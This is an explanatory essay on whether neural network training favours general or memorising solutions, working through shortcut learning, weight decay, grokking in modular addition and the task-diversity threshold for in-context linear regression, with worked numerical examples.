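# Whether training pushes neural networks toward general or specialised solutions

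## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the correct answers and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the difference. Networks often have more weights than there are training examples, and then many quite different settings of the weights reproduce the examples perfectly. Some of these settings implement the rule that produced the data, while others store the examples one by one or rely on a pattern that happens to hold in the examples but fails elsewhere. Researchers disagree about which kind training tends to produce and whether networks become more complex as training goes on.

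Different solutions can fit the same examples. Suppose the examples are four lists of three digits, each with its correct answer: 1, 4, 7 gives 7; 2, 3, 9 gives 9; 0, 5, 6 gives 6; 3, 4, 8 gives 8. The intended rule is "report the largest number". But every list is in increasing order, so "copy the last number" also fits, and so does a table that holds these four answers and is blank for every other list.

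| Way of answering | Four training lists | 2, 5, 8 | 9, 2, 4 | Correct out of all 1,000 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | all correct | no answer | no answer | 4 |
| Copy the last number | all correct | 8, correct | 4, wrong | 385 |
| Report the largest number | all correct | 8, correct | 9, correct | 1,000 |

The *loss* is a single number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. *Gradient descent* calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, uses a small random batch of examples at each step. In the toy case, all three ways of answering make no errors on the training lists. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that once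 the training error is zero, the training objective alone no longer distinguishes among solutions.

*Test data* are examples held back from training. Researchers usually get them by splitting one collection at random, so they resemble the training data, as the list 2, 5, 8 does here. Testing on such data exposes the lookup table but not the copying shortcut. Exposing the shortcut requires *out-of-distribution* data, which come from a different source or range, like the unsorted list 9, 2, 4.

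Real networks do learn rules that work on their training data but fail elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore sort the pictures by shape, number of white pixels or location. This one used location. It did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the category. People would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the right choice.

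Whether "copy the last number" counts as general depends on which lists are considered. It is right on all 120 strictly increasing lists, 116 of which were absent from training, but wrong on most of the full 1,000. A *general solution*, a way of computing the answer that also works on inputs or tasks absent from training, is therefore general only relative to a stated range. A *specialised solution* works only on the training examples or on a limited part of that range. A *memorising solution*, such as the lookup table, is the extreme case.

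Any learner can generalise well only over some range of problems. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) applies the "no free lunch" theorems to networks. These theorems imply that all learners do equally badly on average across every rule that could have produced the data. A network that fails outside its training data may still be generalising. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that label abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, although the patterns look nothing like the training photographs. These classifiers generalise widely, but in a direction nobody intended.

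### Where the pressure comes from

Training examples can leave a huge number of possible functions open. Mingard and colleagues studied functions that assign a label of 0 or 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven binary digits. When 64 of these strings are used for training, 2<sup>64</sup> functions, about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, fit all the training labels. A learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than chance on the other 64 strings. Networks trained on the same data did much better when the target rule was simple and poorly when it was very complex, so something besides the fit to the training data was narrowing the choice of function.

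*Inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. *Training pressure* is a broader term for everything in training that makes some solutions more likely than others, including the loss and any penalty added to it.

Training keeps adjusting a network after it gets every answer right, because the usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the probability the network gives to the correct answer approaches one. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. This is plausible, since confident correct answers leave little error for learning anything else.

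The commonest explicit penalty is *weight decay*, which charges the network for large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total loss in a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2 .$$

θ stands for all the weights, D is the number of training examples, and p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) is the probability the network gives the correct answer y<sub>i</sub> for the input x<sub>i</sub>. The *parameter norm* ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pushes the weights up, because larger weights make correct answers more confident, while the second pulls them down. Of two solutions that get the training examples right, the one that needs a smaller norm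 for the same confidence reaches a lower total. Varma and colleagues call this property *efficiency*. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes how weight decay also evens out the speed at which different layers learn in networks with normalisation layers.

Choices outside the formula, such as architecture, also create pressure. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have kept the network from using location to tell stars from moons.

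Even the way a model's function depends on its weights can change which solution training reaches. In an example with two weights, if the data require only that x<sub>1</sub> + 2x<sub>2</sub> = 2, a whole line of pairs fits. Gradient descent from (0, 0) always changes x<sub>2</sub> twice as much as x<sub>1</sub>, so it stops at (0.4, 0.8), the solution nearest the origin. If x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are instead the squares of two other numbers, and gradient descent adjusts those numbers from tiny positive values, each x grows in proportion to its own size, and x<sub>2</sub> has twice the proportional growth rate. When the equation holds, x<sub>1</sub> is still close to zero, so the result is close to (0, 1). This solution uses almost only x<sub>2</sub>, although the loss is the same function of x in both runs and neither run includes a penalty. Zhao shows that, in general, the direct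 run reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares, while the squared version reaches the non-negative solution with the smallest plain sum, in the limit of small starting values and under some regularity conditions.

Initial weights matter in larger networks as well. When Mingard and colleagues drew them from a distribution eight times as wide, the network's preference for simple functions weakened, and its errors on simple targets rose sharply. For quadratic networks, a simplified class that allows exact analysis, *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) finds that training ends at the zero-error solution closest to the initial weights.

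The optimiser, the procedure for updating the weights, can by itself determine whether a network learns a shared rule or memorises cases. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) built a small network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, joined by a common middle layer. All 49 combinations required the same simple mapping, but training covered only 14 of them. With SGD, the network also gave correct outputs for the combinations it had never seen. With a simplified form of Muon, a newer and faster optimiser that makes the update equally large in every direction it touches, the network memorised the 14 and did poorly on the rest. Both runs fitted the training data perfectly. This was a small linear network, so the result does not show that Muon generally leads to memorising. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal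 Networks* (2026) finds that step size can also influence the solution in another simplified class of networks.

### Three answers

Some researchers hold that training favours general solutions because one rule takes less to represent than many exceptions. Varma and colleagues make this argument in terms of *circuits*, parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. A memorising circuit has to change with nearly every example added to the training set, so it needs more and more parameter norm. A general circuit already handles the new example, so its norm doesn't need to grow. Given enough data, weight decay, which penalises parameter norm, should then favour the general circuit. They developed the argument to explain *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to answer unseen cases correctly. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*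 goes further, proposing that deep learning works because it is in effect a search for simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data, though its author describes it as far from finished research.

Others hold that training favours whatever narrow solution suffices. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a network trained to tell categories apart picks up any feature that does so reliably on the given dataset, even if that feature has little to do with what defines the category. If most cows in the photographs stand on grass, for example, the network can use the grass to identify them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested an extreme case, with data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the complex features left the networks' classification perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance,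 which showed that the networks relied only on the simple feature. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that has resisted engineers for decades is probably a shortcut.

The remaining answer is that training starts with simple solutions and adds complexity as needed to fit the data. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show how this can happen. In a linear network with very small initial weights, the weights grow exponentially, and fastest along the direction in which inputs and outputs correlate most strongly. That direction soon becomes much larger than the others, so the whole network behaves as if it had a single working unit. The loss levels off until another direction has grown enough to matter, then drops again. Under other initial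 weights, the same architectures can learn smoothly, without these stages. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, connect the sequence to the amount of data. In their account, a more complex feature replaces a simple one only when the improvement in prediction outweighs the longer description.

There is good evidence that networks learn simple statistics early. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, collects results in which networks first learn differences between class averages, then correlations between pairs of variables, and only later subtler structure. It also raises the possibility that networks are actually biased toward frequent patterns, and learn simple patterns early only because those patterns are common.

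These answers conflict less than they seem to. In the efficiency argument, the alternative to the general rule is a list of exceptions, while in the shortcut argument it is a narrower rule. In the toy case, "copy the last number" takes less computation than "report the largest", and both are more efficient than a long table. Pressure toward efficiency could therefore eliminate the table and still lead to the shortcut. The outcome then depends largely on whether the training data leave an efficient shortcut available and on how many examples contradict it.

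### What "specialised" and "simple" can mean

People also call a part of a network specialised when it performs one function, but having such parts doesn't determine how widely the network's solution works. A network might find the largest of three numbers with one part that compares the first two and another that compares the larger of those with the third. Each part is specialised, yet the network is right on every list. A memorised table can be spread across all the weights with no separable parts. *Modularity* is the division of a network into parts that are densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other, or that each serve a separate function.

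Networks with separate parts can even have narrower solutions. Dragutinović and colleagues found that a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, generalised to unseen but related data when trained with SGD but not when trained with Muon. They suggest that Muon trains all the attention heads (the units that move information between positions in the input) at once, so related concepts may end up in separate heads instead of sharing one representation.

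"Simple" also needs defining, because researchers measure complexity in at least three ways. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to describe a model plus the number needed to describe the data given that model. The theoretical ideal for measuring the model's part is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. No procedure can compute it in general, so Mingard and colleagues used a file-compression measure instead. A table needs about 13 bits to store each toy list with its answer, so it grows with every entry, while a program that finds the largest number has a fixed length.

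Parameter norm is far easier to compute, but it is a property of a particular setting of the weights, not of the function's decisions. Multiplying the last layer of a typical classifier by ten raises the norm without changing any decision.

The number of distinct mechanisms is the hardest of the three to define precisely. Zhang and colleagues come closest by counting effective units, which are neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads, depending on the architecture. But one mechanism may need several units. The number of mechanisms also may not track description length. A table of four entries contains four trivial mechanisms, but it can have a shorter description than a single long formula, which is one mechanism.

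In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proved that two of the measures, parameter norm and program length, are closely related under some conditions. Let N be the smallest squared parameter norm among networks that compute a given function, counted in units of the squared rounding step of the weights. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the same function. As K grows, the ratio of N to K / log<sub>2</sub> K approaches one. The logarithm appears because most of the information lies in which weights are non-zero, and specifying the position of one weight takes a number of bits logarithmic in the number of possible positions. The proof covers networks that apply the same block repeatedly and store weights at fixed precision, and it concerns only the network with the smallest norm, which gradient descent may never reach.

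## Modular addition: memorising first, the rule later

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. In general, the task is to compute a + b mod p, where a and b run from 0 to p − 1, so the full addition table has p² entries. Researchers train a network on part of the table and test it on the rest. The table is small enough that they can check every possible input. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

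Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported the effect of training on such tables for a long time. Their best-known run used division mod 97, with half the table for training. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely moved until about step 100,000 and neared 100% only around step one million. They named this delayed improvement on unseen entries grokking.

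The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another table, for combining permutations of five objects, each 1% of data removed increased the time to generalise by 40–50% when the training share was around 25–30%. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. The network failed to generalise on some tables. On x³ + xy² + y mod 97, it only memorised the training entries within the allotted 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table.

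### A rule made of rotations

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer computes its answers. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the table for p = 113. The network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. Angles suit the task because they wrap round after a full turn, as the sums wrap round at p.

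A sum with p = 7 shows the steps. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 mod 7.

1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the sine and cosine of an angle. Seven numbers spaced evenly round a circle are 51.4° apart, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°.
2. The middle of the network combines these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. For the cosine, it uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which here gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22. The matching identity for the sine gives 0.97. Together they fix the angle at 102.9°, which is where 2 sits.
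3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score, the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and the angle of c. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when the two angles coincide, at c = 2.
4. The network does all this at several frequencies at once and adds up the scores. At the second frequency each number is two-sevenths of a turn from the next, at the third three-sevenths, and so on.

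| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score, frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. A wider lead matters more when the modulus is large, because a single frequency then separates the right answer from the closest wrong one by very little (only 0.0015 at p = 113). The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

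The evidence for this interpretation is unusually strong because it comes from experiments that removed parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harming performance.

Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers track how it developed. At regular points in training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training data without them. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised and did not use the five frequencies. The trigonometric circuit formed gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while test performance stayed poor. Test accuracy rose sharply only after that, as the memorised component shrank.

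Changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different mechanism for the same sums, according to earlier work described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). For modular multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks turn the problem into addition. Every non-zero number mod 7, for example, is a power of 3, so two such numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³ mod 7, their product is 3⁵, which is 5 mod 7.

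The switch from memory to rule also seems to make the network simpler. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained a 48-layer transformer on tables mod 97 and estimated how compressible its weights were. They rounded the weights to four levels and scored four-by-four blocks by how easily short programs generate such patterns. The estimated complexity stayed high during memorisation, fell steeply as the rule emerged and ended at its lowest point. By then they could bypass a run of middle layers with almost no loss of accuracy. The block score is a crude measure of description length, but it clearly fell rather than growing steadily.

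### Why the rule displaces the list

Varma and colleagues attribute the switch to efficiency. For the same parameter norm, the general circuit produces larger logits (the raw scores for the candidate answers) and so more confident answers. Training accuracy cannot explain the switch, since the memorised answers were already right.

Their explanation requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but that the network learns more slowly. The network therefore memorises first. Afterwards, under weight decay, gradient descent can still lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

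They tested this logic in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training data. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the output. With all three conditions in place, test loss fell late, as in grokking. The loss never fell when the general table was less efficient, and it fell at once when both tables were equally quick to learn. The simulation shows that the three conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

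The size of the training set makes the account testable. Suppose a memorising circuit needs a squared norm of c<sub>0</sub> + cD to answer D training examples with a given confidence, while a general circuit needs g whatever D is. The straight line is a simplification; the argument needs only a cost that rises with D. The two costs are equal at the *critical dataset size*:

$$D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{g - c_0}{c}$$

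Suppose c<sub>0</sub> is 100, c is 0.25 and g is 600, all invented numbers. At 1,000 examples the weight-decay penalty is 350 for memorising and 600 for the rule, so weight decay favours memorising. At 2,000 examples both penalties are 600. At 4,000 examples the penalty for memorising is 1,100, so weight decay favours the rule. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties and leaves the crossover at 2,000, as long as the two penalties grow in the same proportion when confidence rises. Stronger weight decay should therefore make the switch happen earlier without changing which solution the network ends up with.

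Varma and colleagues directly tested the assumption about how much parameter norm each solution needs, using addition mod 113. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these networks could only memorise. As the training set grew, these networks needed more norm to produce the same logits, while networks that relied on the trigonometric rule needed the same norm at every size. The norm required varied a good deal between runs, perhaps because some sets of frequencies need less than others.

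The more surprising prediction was *ungrokking*. A network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on fewer examples than the critical number, because memorising so few examples takes smaller weights than the rule does. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the whole table and then on small subsets of it. As predicted, test accuracy stayed high for the larger subsets, dropped to nearly zero below a sharp threshold, and barely changed with the strength of weight decay. Similar results on further tasks make this the best evidence for the theory. The results also show that a network can lose the general solution even when further training includes no new or contradictory examples.

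*Semi-grokking* is a delayed rise to middling test accuracy. It can occur near the critical size, when the two circuits are about equally efficient. In the example shown, test accuracy levelled off at 83%. The evidence here is thinner because only about 6 of 200 runs clearly ended in this state, all with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. The theory also allowed for one circuit to take over completely instead.

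### Grokking without weight decay

The million-step run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only pressure toward the rule. It does help, since in their other experiments it more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. Varma and colleagues call grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent has a weaker bias of its own toward efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking is usually slower without weight decay.

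Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, locate the cause in the network's features, the quantities it computes from the input before combining them into an answer. Early in training a network can behave almost exactly like a linear model:

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

Here w<sub>0</sub> is the initial weights, and the gradient term acts as a set of features that stays fixed during training. In this "lazy" regime, the network can fit the training data even if the initial features suit the task badly, but it then generalises poorly. Later the weights move far enough to change the features (the "rich" regime), and test performance improves.

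Their main example is a target that depends on the square of a single direction in a D-dimensional input. To generalise, a network needs on the order of D² examples with fixed features, but only on the order of D if it learns its features. If the number of training examples falls between these two, a network that learns its features late will grok. Kumar and colleagues lengthened the delay by multiplying the network's output by a larger constant, which makes training lazier, and removed it by using a smaller one. Adjusting only that constant also eliminated grokking in the kind of transformer Nanda and colleagues used.

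Kumar and colleagues observed grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, both in their polynomial example and on modular arithmetic. The parameter norm rose throughout, so grokking doesn't require a falling norm. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) states that, to its authors' knowledge, regression tasks (those with numerical targets) cannot show grokking without weight decay. The polynomial example appears to be a counterexample.

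Changes in features can't fully explain late generalisation either. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews linear models that generalise late although their features never change.

Rounding is a more mundane obstacle. The softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) noticed that when the right answer's logit is much larger than the rest, the other exponentials are too small to change the sum at the computer's precision. The computed loss then becomes exactly zero, and the right answer no longer contributes to the gradient. Networks tend to reach this point because scaling up the logits keeps lowering the loss even after every training answer is right.

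Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. When they trained without weight decay on 40% of the table for p = 113, test accuracy stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax, but the replacement led to grokking, and the parameter norm again rose. They also built an optimiser that removes the part of each update that only scales the logits, and this eliminated the delay. In their account, scaling the logits delays learning of the rule and rounding can prevent it entirely, while weight decay helps by limiting the size of the logits.

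The replacement function also changes what the network is trained to minimise, which leaves some doubt about why results improved. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) removed much of that doubt by correcting the arithmetic without changing the loss function. They trained networks on a² + b² mod 97 without weight decay. With the standard code, test accuracy reached 61%, then fell to 23% when rounding errors set in. With the corrected code, it kept rising to 85%. On addition mod 31 with weight decay, the correction made grokking faster in all five runs. So some failures to generalise that look like a preference for memorising are caused by numerical errors.

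Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, attribute generalisation mainly to symmetries of the task, such as a + b = b + a. They too reached perfect test accuracy without weight decay, using 80% of the table. Their networks generalised once their outputs on symmetric pairs agreed closely enough. This is weak evidence that symmetry causes generalisation, because any network that answers every pair correctly must give the same answer to a + b and b + a. Their finding that training aimed at these symmetries speeds up grokking is stronger evidence.

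These explanations mostly address different parts of the process. Slow feature learning and growing logits can explain why the network learns the rule late, and rounding explains why it sometimes never does. Efficiency explains which solution the network ends up with and why that depends on the amount of data. The other explanations offer no obvious reason why a network would lose a rule it has already learned when training examples are removed. It is still unclear which pressure favours the rule when nothing penalises large weights.

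### How long the delay lasts

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the wait between memorising and generalising. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction at each step, so the time needed to get from a large norm to a small one grows with the logarithm of their ratio:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}$$

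η is the step size, λ the strength of weight decay, and the two norms are those at memorisation and after grokking. For addition mod 97, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the average time to generalise from 12,700 steps to 2,100. At 0.01 no run generalised within 15,000 steps, which the formula would lead one to expect even if grokking came eventually. At 5 none did either, because the penalty kept the network from memorising in the first place. All these runs used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight. Plain SGD with the same settings as the successful runs at λ = 1 never memorised, so it never grokked.

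The average delay was much longer for multiplication mod 97 than for addition, at 3,320 steps against about 960 (two sets of addition runs averaged 950 and 1,000). Truong and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger norm needed to memorise a multiplication table, but their own figures don't support this. The squared norm fell from 9,622 to 394 for multiplication and from 4,297 to 307 for addition. The logarithms of these ratios are 3.2 and 2.6, so the formula predicts a delay about a fifth longer for multiplication, whereas the measured delay was about three and a half times as long. It also isn't obvious that a multiplication table should be harder to memorise. Power and colleagues point out that, apart from the entries with zero, multiplication mod p is the same table as addition mod p − 1 with the symbols renamed.

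On sparse parity there was no delay. In this task the network sees a long string of bits and must report whether the number of ones in a few particular positions is odd. In all 15 runs, test accuracy rose with training accuracy or before it, and the norm was higher at the end than at memorisation. This fits the formula, which predicts a delay only when the norm still has to fall after memorisation. But Prieto and colleagues observed grokking on sparse parity with a different set-up, so the lack of delay isn't a fixed property of the task.

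*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* points out that models with fixed features and models with changing features both give a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ). Even a formula that predicted delays perfectly would therefore not establish why grokking happens.

Details of the network can matter more than anything in the formula. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, varied four design choices on addition mod 113. Only 2 of 10 runs of the plain one-layer version passed 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs, taking 44,100 on average. When the internal vectors were forced to a fixed length and the output weights were normalised, all 10 runs passed 95%, after 660 epochs on average. All 25 plain two-layer runs also passed 95%, but 22 later fell below it at least once, even though the training set hadn't changed. At the end, 23 of the 25 were above it.

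### How many examples the rule needs

The critical dataset size also depends on how the input represents the problem. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The networks read and wrote numbers in a chosen base. In every base they fitted the training data early, and the long delay before generalising appeared only when the training set had too few different integers. Reaching 90% accuracy within 30,000 steps took about 400 integers in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8.

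Carrying explains the difference. To compute 3n + 1, the network must multiply each digit by three, add the carry from the digit to its right and pass on a new carry. In base 6, the new carry depends only on the digit itself. In base 8, it can also depend on the incoming carry. Tripling a 5 gives 15, which passes on 1, but adding an incoming carry of 1 gives 16, which passes on 2. A change in the last digit can therefore affect every digit of the result.

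Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted from this, before training, that bases divisible by three would need fewer examples, and they did. When she replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, the bases divisible by five became the easy ones. On Varma and colleagues' account, a simpler rule would need less norm and so overtake memorising sooner. This explanation is plausible, but she measured examples and accuracy, not the norms of competing circuits.

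Making memorisation harder can have a similar effect. Prieto and colleagues did this by giving each number in modular addition a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own separate input. Training and test accuracy then rose together. The sums were the same, so the delay depends on the combination of task, input format and network, not on modular addition alone.

### From number tables to language models

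Grokking tends to be weaker outside such tables. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in a somewhat unusual set-up and usually less dramatically.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated how much language models can memorise by training them on random strings, which contain no rule to learn. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. Models trained on real text memorised until they reached this capacity. As the dataset grew beyond it, they stored less about individual examples and generalised more.

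Limited storage puts a different pressure on a network than a penalty on its weights does. The transformer that Power and colleagues used had about 400,000 weights outside its embedding. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 1.4 million bits, while all 9,409 answers in a table mod 97 take about 62,000. If the estimate carries over to such a small network, the transformer had more than twenty times the capacity it needed to memorise the whole table, yet it still learned the rule. A language model trained on far more text than it can store must leave out most of the details, whatever the penalty on its weights.

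Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the delay in checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter language model trained in a single pass over its text. They found that performance on test tasks could improve well after the loss on the relevant training text had settled. The timing differed between groups of data, so the model did not switch all at once.

Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect this. In modular addition, the possible circuits fall into two groups with nothing in between, one quick to learn but inefficient, the other slow to learn but efficient. Predicting text requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, and the circuits for these probably cover a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. Many small replacements of one circuit by another, at different times, would then look like gradual improvement, even if each followed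 the same course as the switch in modular addition.

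## Linear regression from examples in the prompt: how many tasks make a general learner

A network can memorise whole tasks as well as single answers. Language models can pick up a task from the prompt, the text they receive as input, without any change to their weights. For example, a model given a few English sentences with Italian translations can often translate the next sentence. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The model might recognise a task it memorised in training, or it might have a general procedure for working out tasks, including new ones, from examples.

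Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the choice between general and specialised solutions in linear regression, where they could calculate the ideal behaviour for each. A task is a fixed list of eight numbers, w. Each prompt contains up to 16 pairs of an input x, a list of eight random numbers, and a target y. The target is the sum of the products of matching numbers in x and w, plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. The transformer never receives w. It predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs, and the loss is the average squared error.

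Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and they trained the network only on those. M is the *task diversity*. Every training prompt had fresh inputs and noise, so the network could memorise the tasks but not the prompts. The researchers then tested the network on new tasks from the same distribution.

### The two ideal predictors

The memorising predictor treats every prompt as coming from one of the M training tasks. Its estimate of w is a weighted average of the stored tasks, with most of the weight on those that fit the pairs seen so far:

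$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\right)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(l)}\!\cdot x_j\right)^2\right)}$$

σ² is the noise variance, and j runs over the pairs in the prompt. No other predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks.

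The general predictor uses only the fact that tasks come from the bell curve. The best estimate is then *ridge regression*, an ordinary least-squares fit pulled towards zero:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \left(X^{\mathsf T}X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^{\mathsf T} y$$

X holds one input per row, y holds the targets, and I is the identity matrix.

In one dimension, a task is a single slope. Suppose the stored slopes are 1 and −1, and the prompt comes from a new task with slope 0.5. The first pair is x = 1, y = 0.5, with no noise, though both predictors still allow for a noise variance of 0.25. Slope 1 misses the target by 0.5, so its weight before normalising is exp(−0.25/0.5) = 0.607. Slope −1 misses by 1.5 and gets exp(−2.25/0.5) = 0.011. The memorising predictor's answer at x = 1 is therefore (0.607 − 0.011)/(0.607 + 0.011), or about 0.96. Ridge regression gives 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4. Repeating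 the same pair has opposite effects on the two:

| Pairs in the prompt | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.492 |

With more examples from a task whose true slope is 0.5, the memorising predictor settles on the nearest stored slope, which is wrong, while ridge regression approaches 0.5. Memorising is better on a training task. If the true slope is 1 and the first pair is x = 1, y = 1, the memorising predictor estimates the slope as 0.999, while ridge regression estimates it as 0.8.

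### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched the memorising predictor's. The transformer did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. At 2<sup>15</sup> tasks (32,768), it did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorising predictor still did much worse. The transformer's success was therefore not merely a result of the training tasks covering the space of possible tasks.

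Raventós and colleagues then trained on more prompts per task without adding tasks. In their base model, which had eight layers, this encouraged memorising only below a threshold between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> tasks. Above the threshold, more training brought the predictions closer to ridge regression, although one would expect extra training on the same tasks to encourage memorising however many there were. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the batch size or the number of steps. A small model with four layers had a lower threshold, about 2<sup>11.5</sup>, or 2,900 tasks.

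Above the threshold, the network generalises even though memorising would give a lower training loss and the main runs had no weight decay to counter that. This is a stronger result than the one for modular addition, where the rule and the memorised table both fit the training data perfectly.

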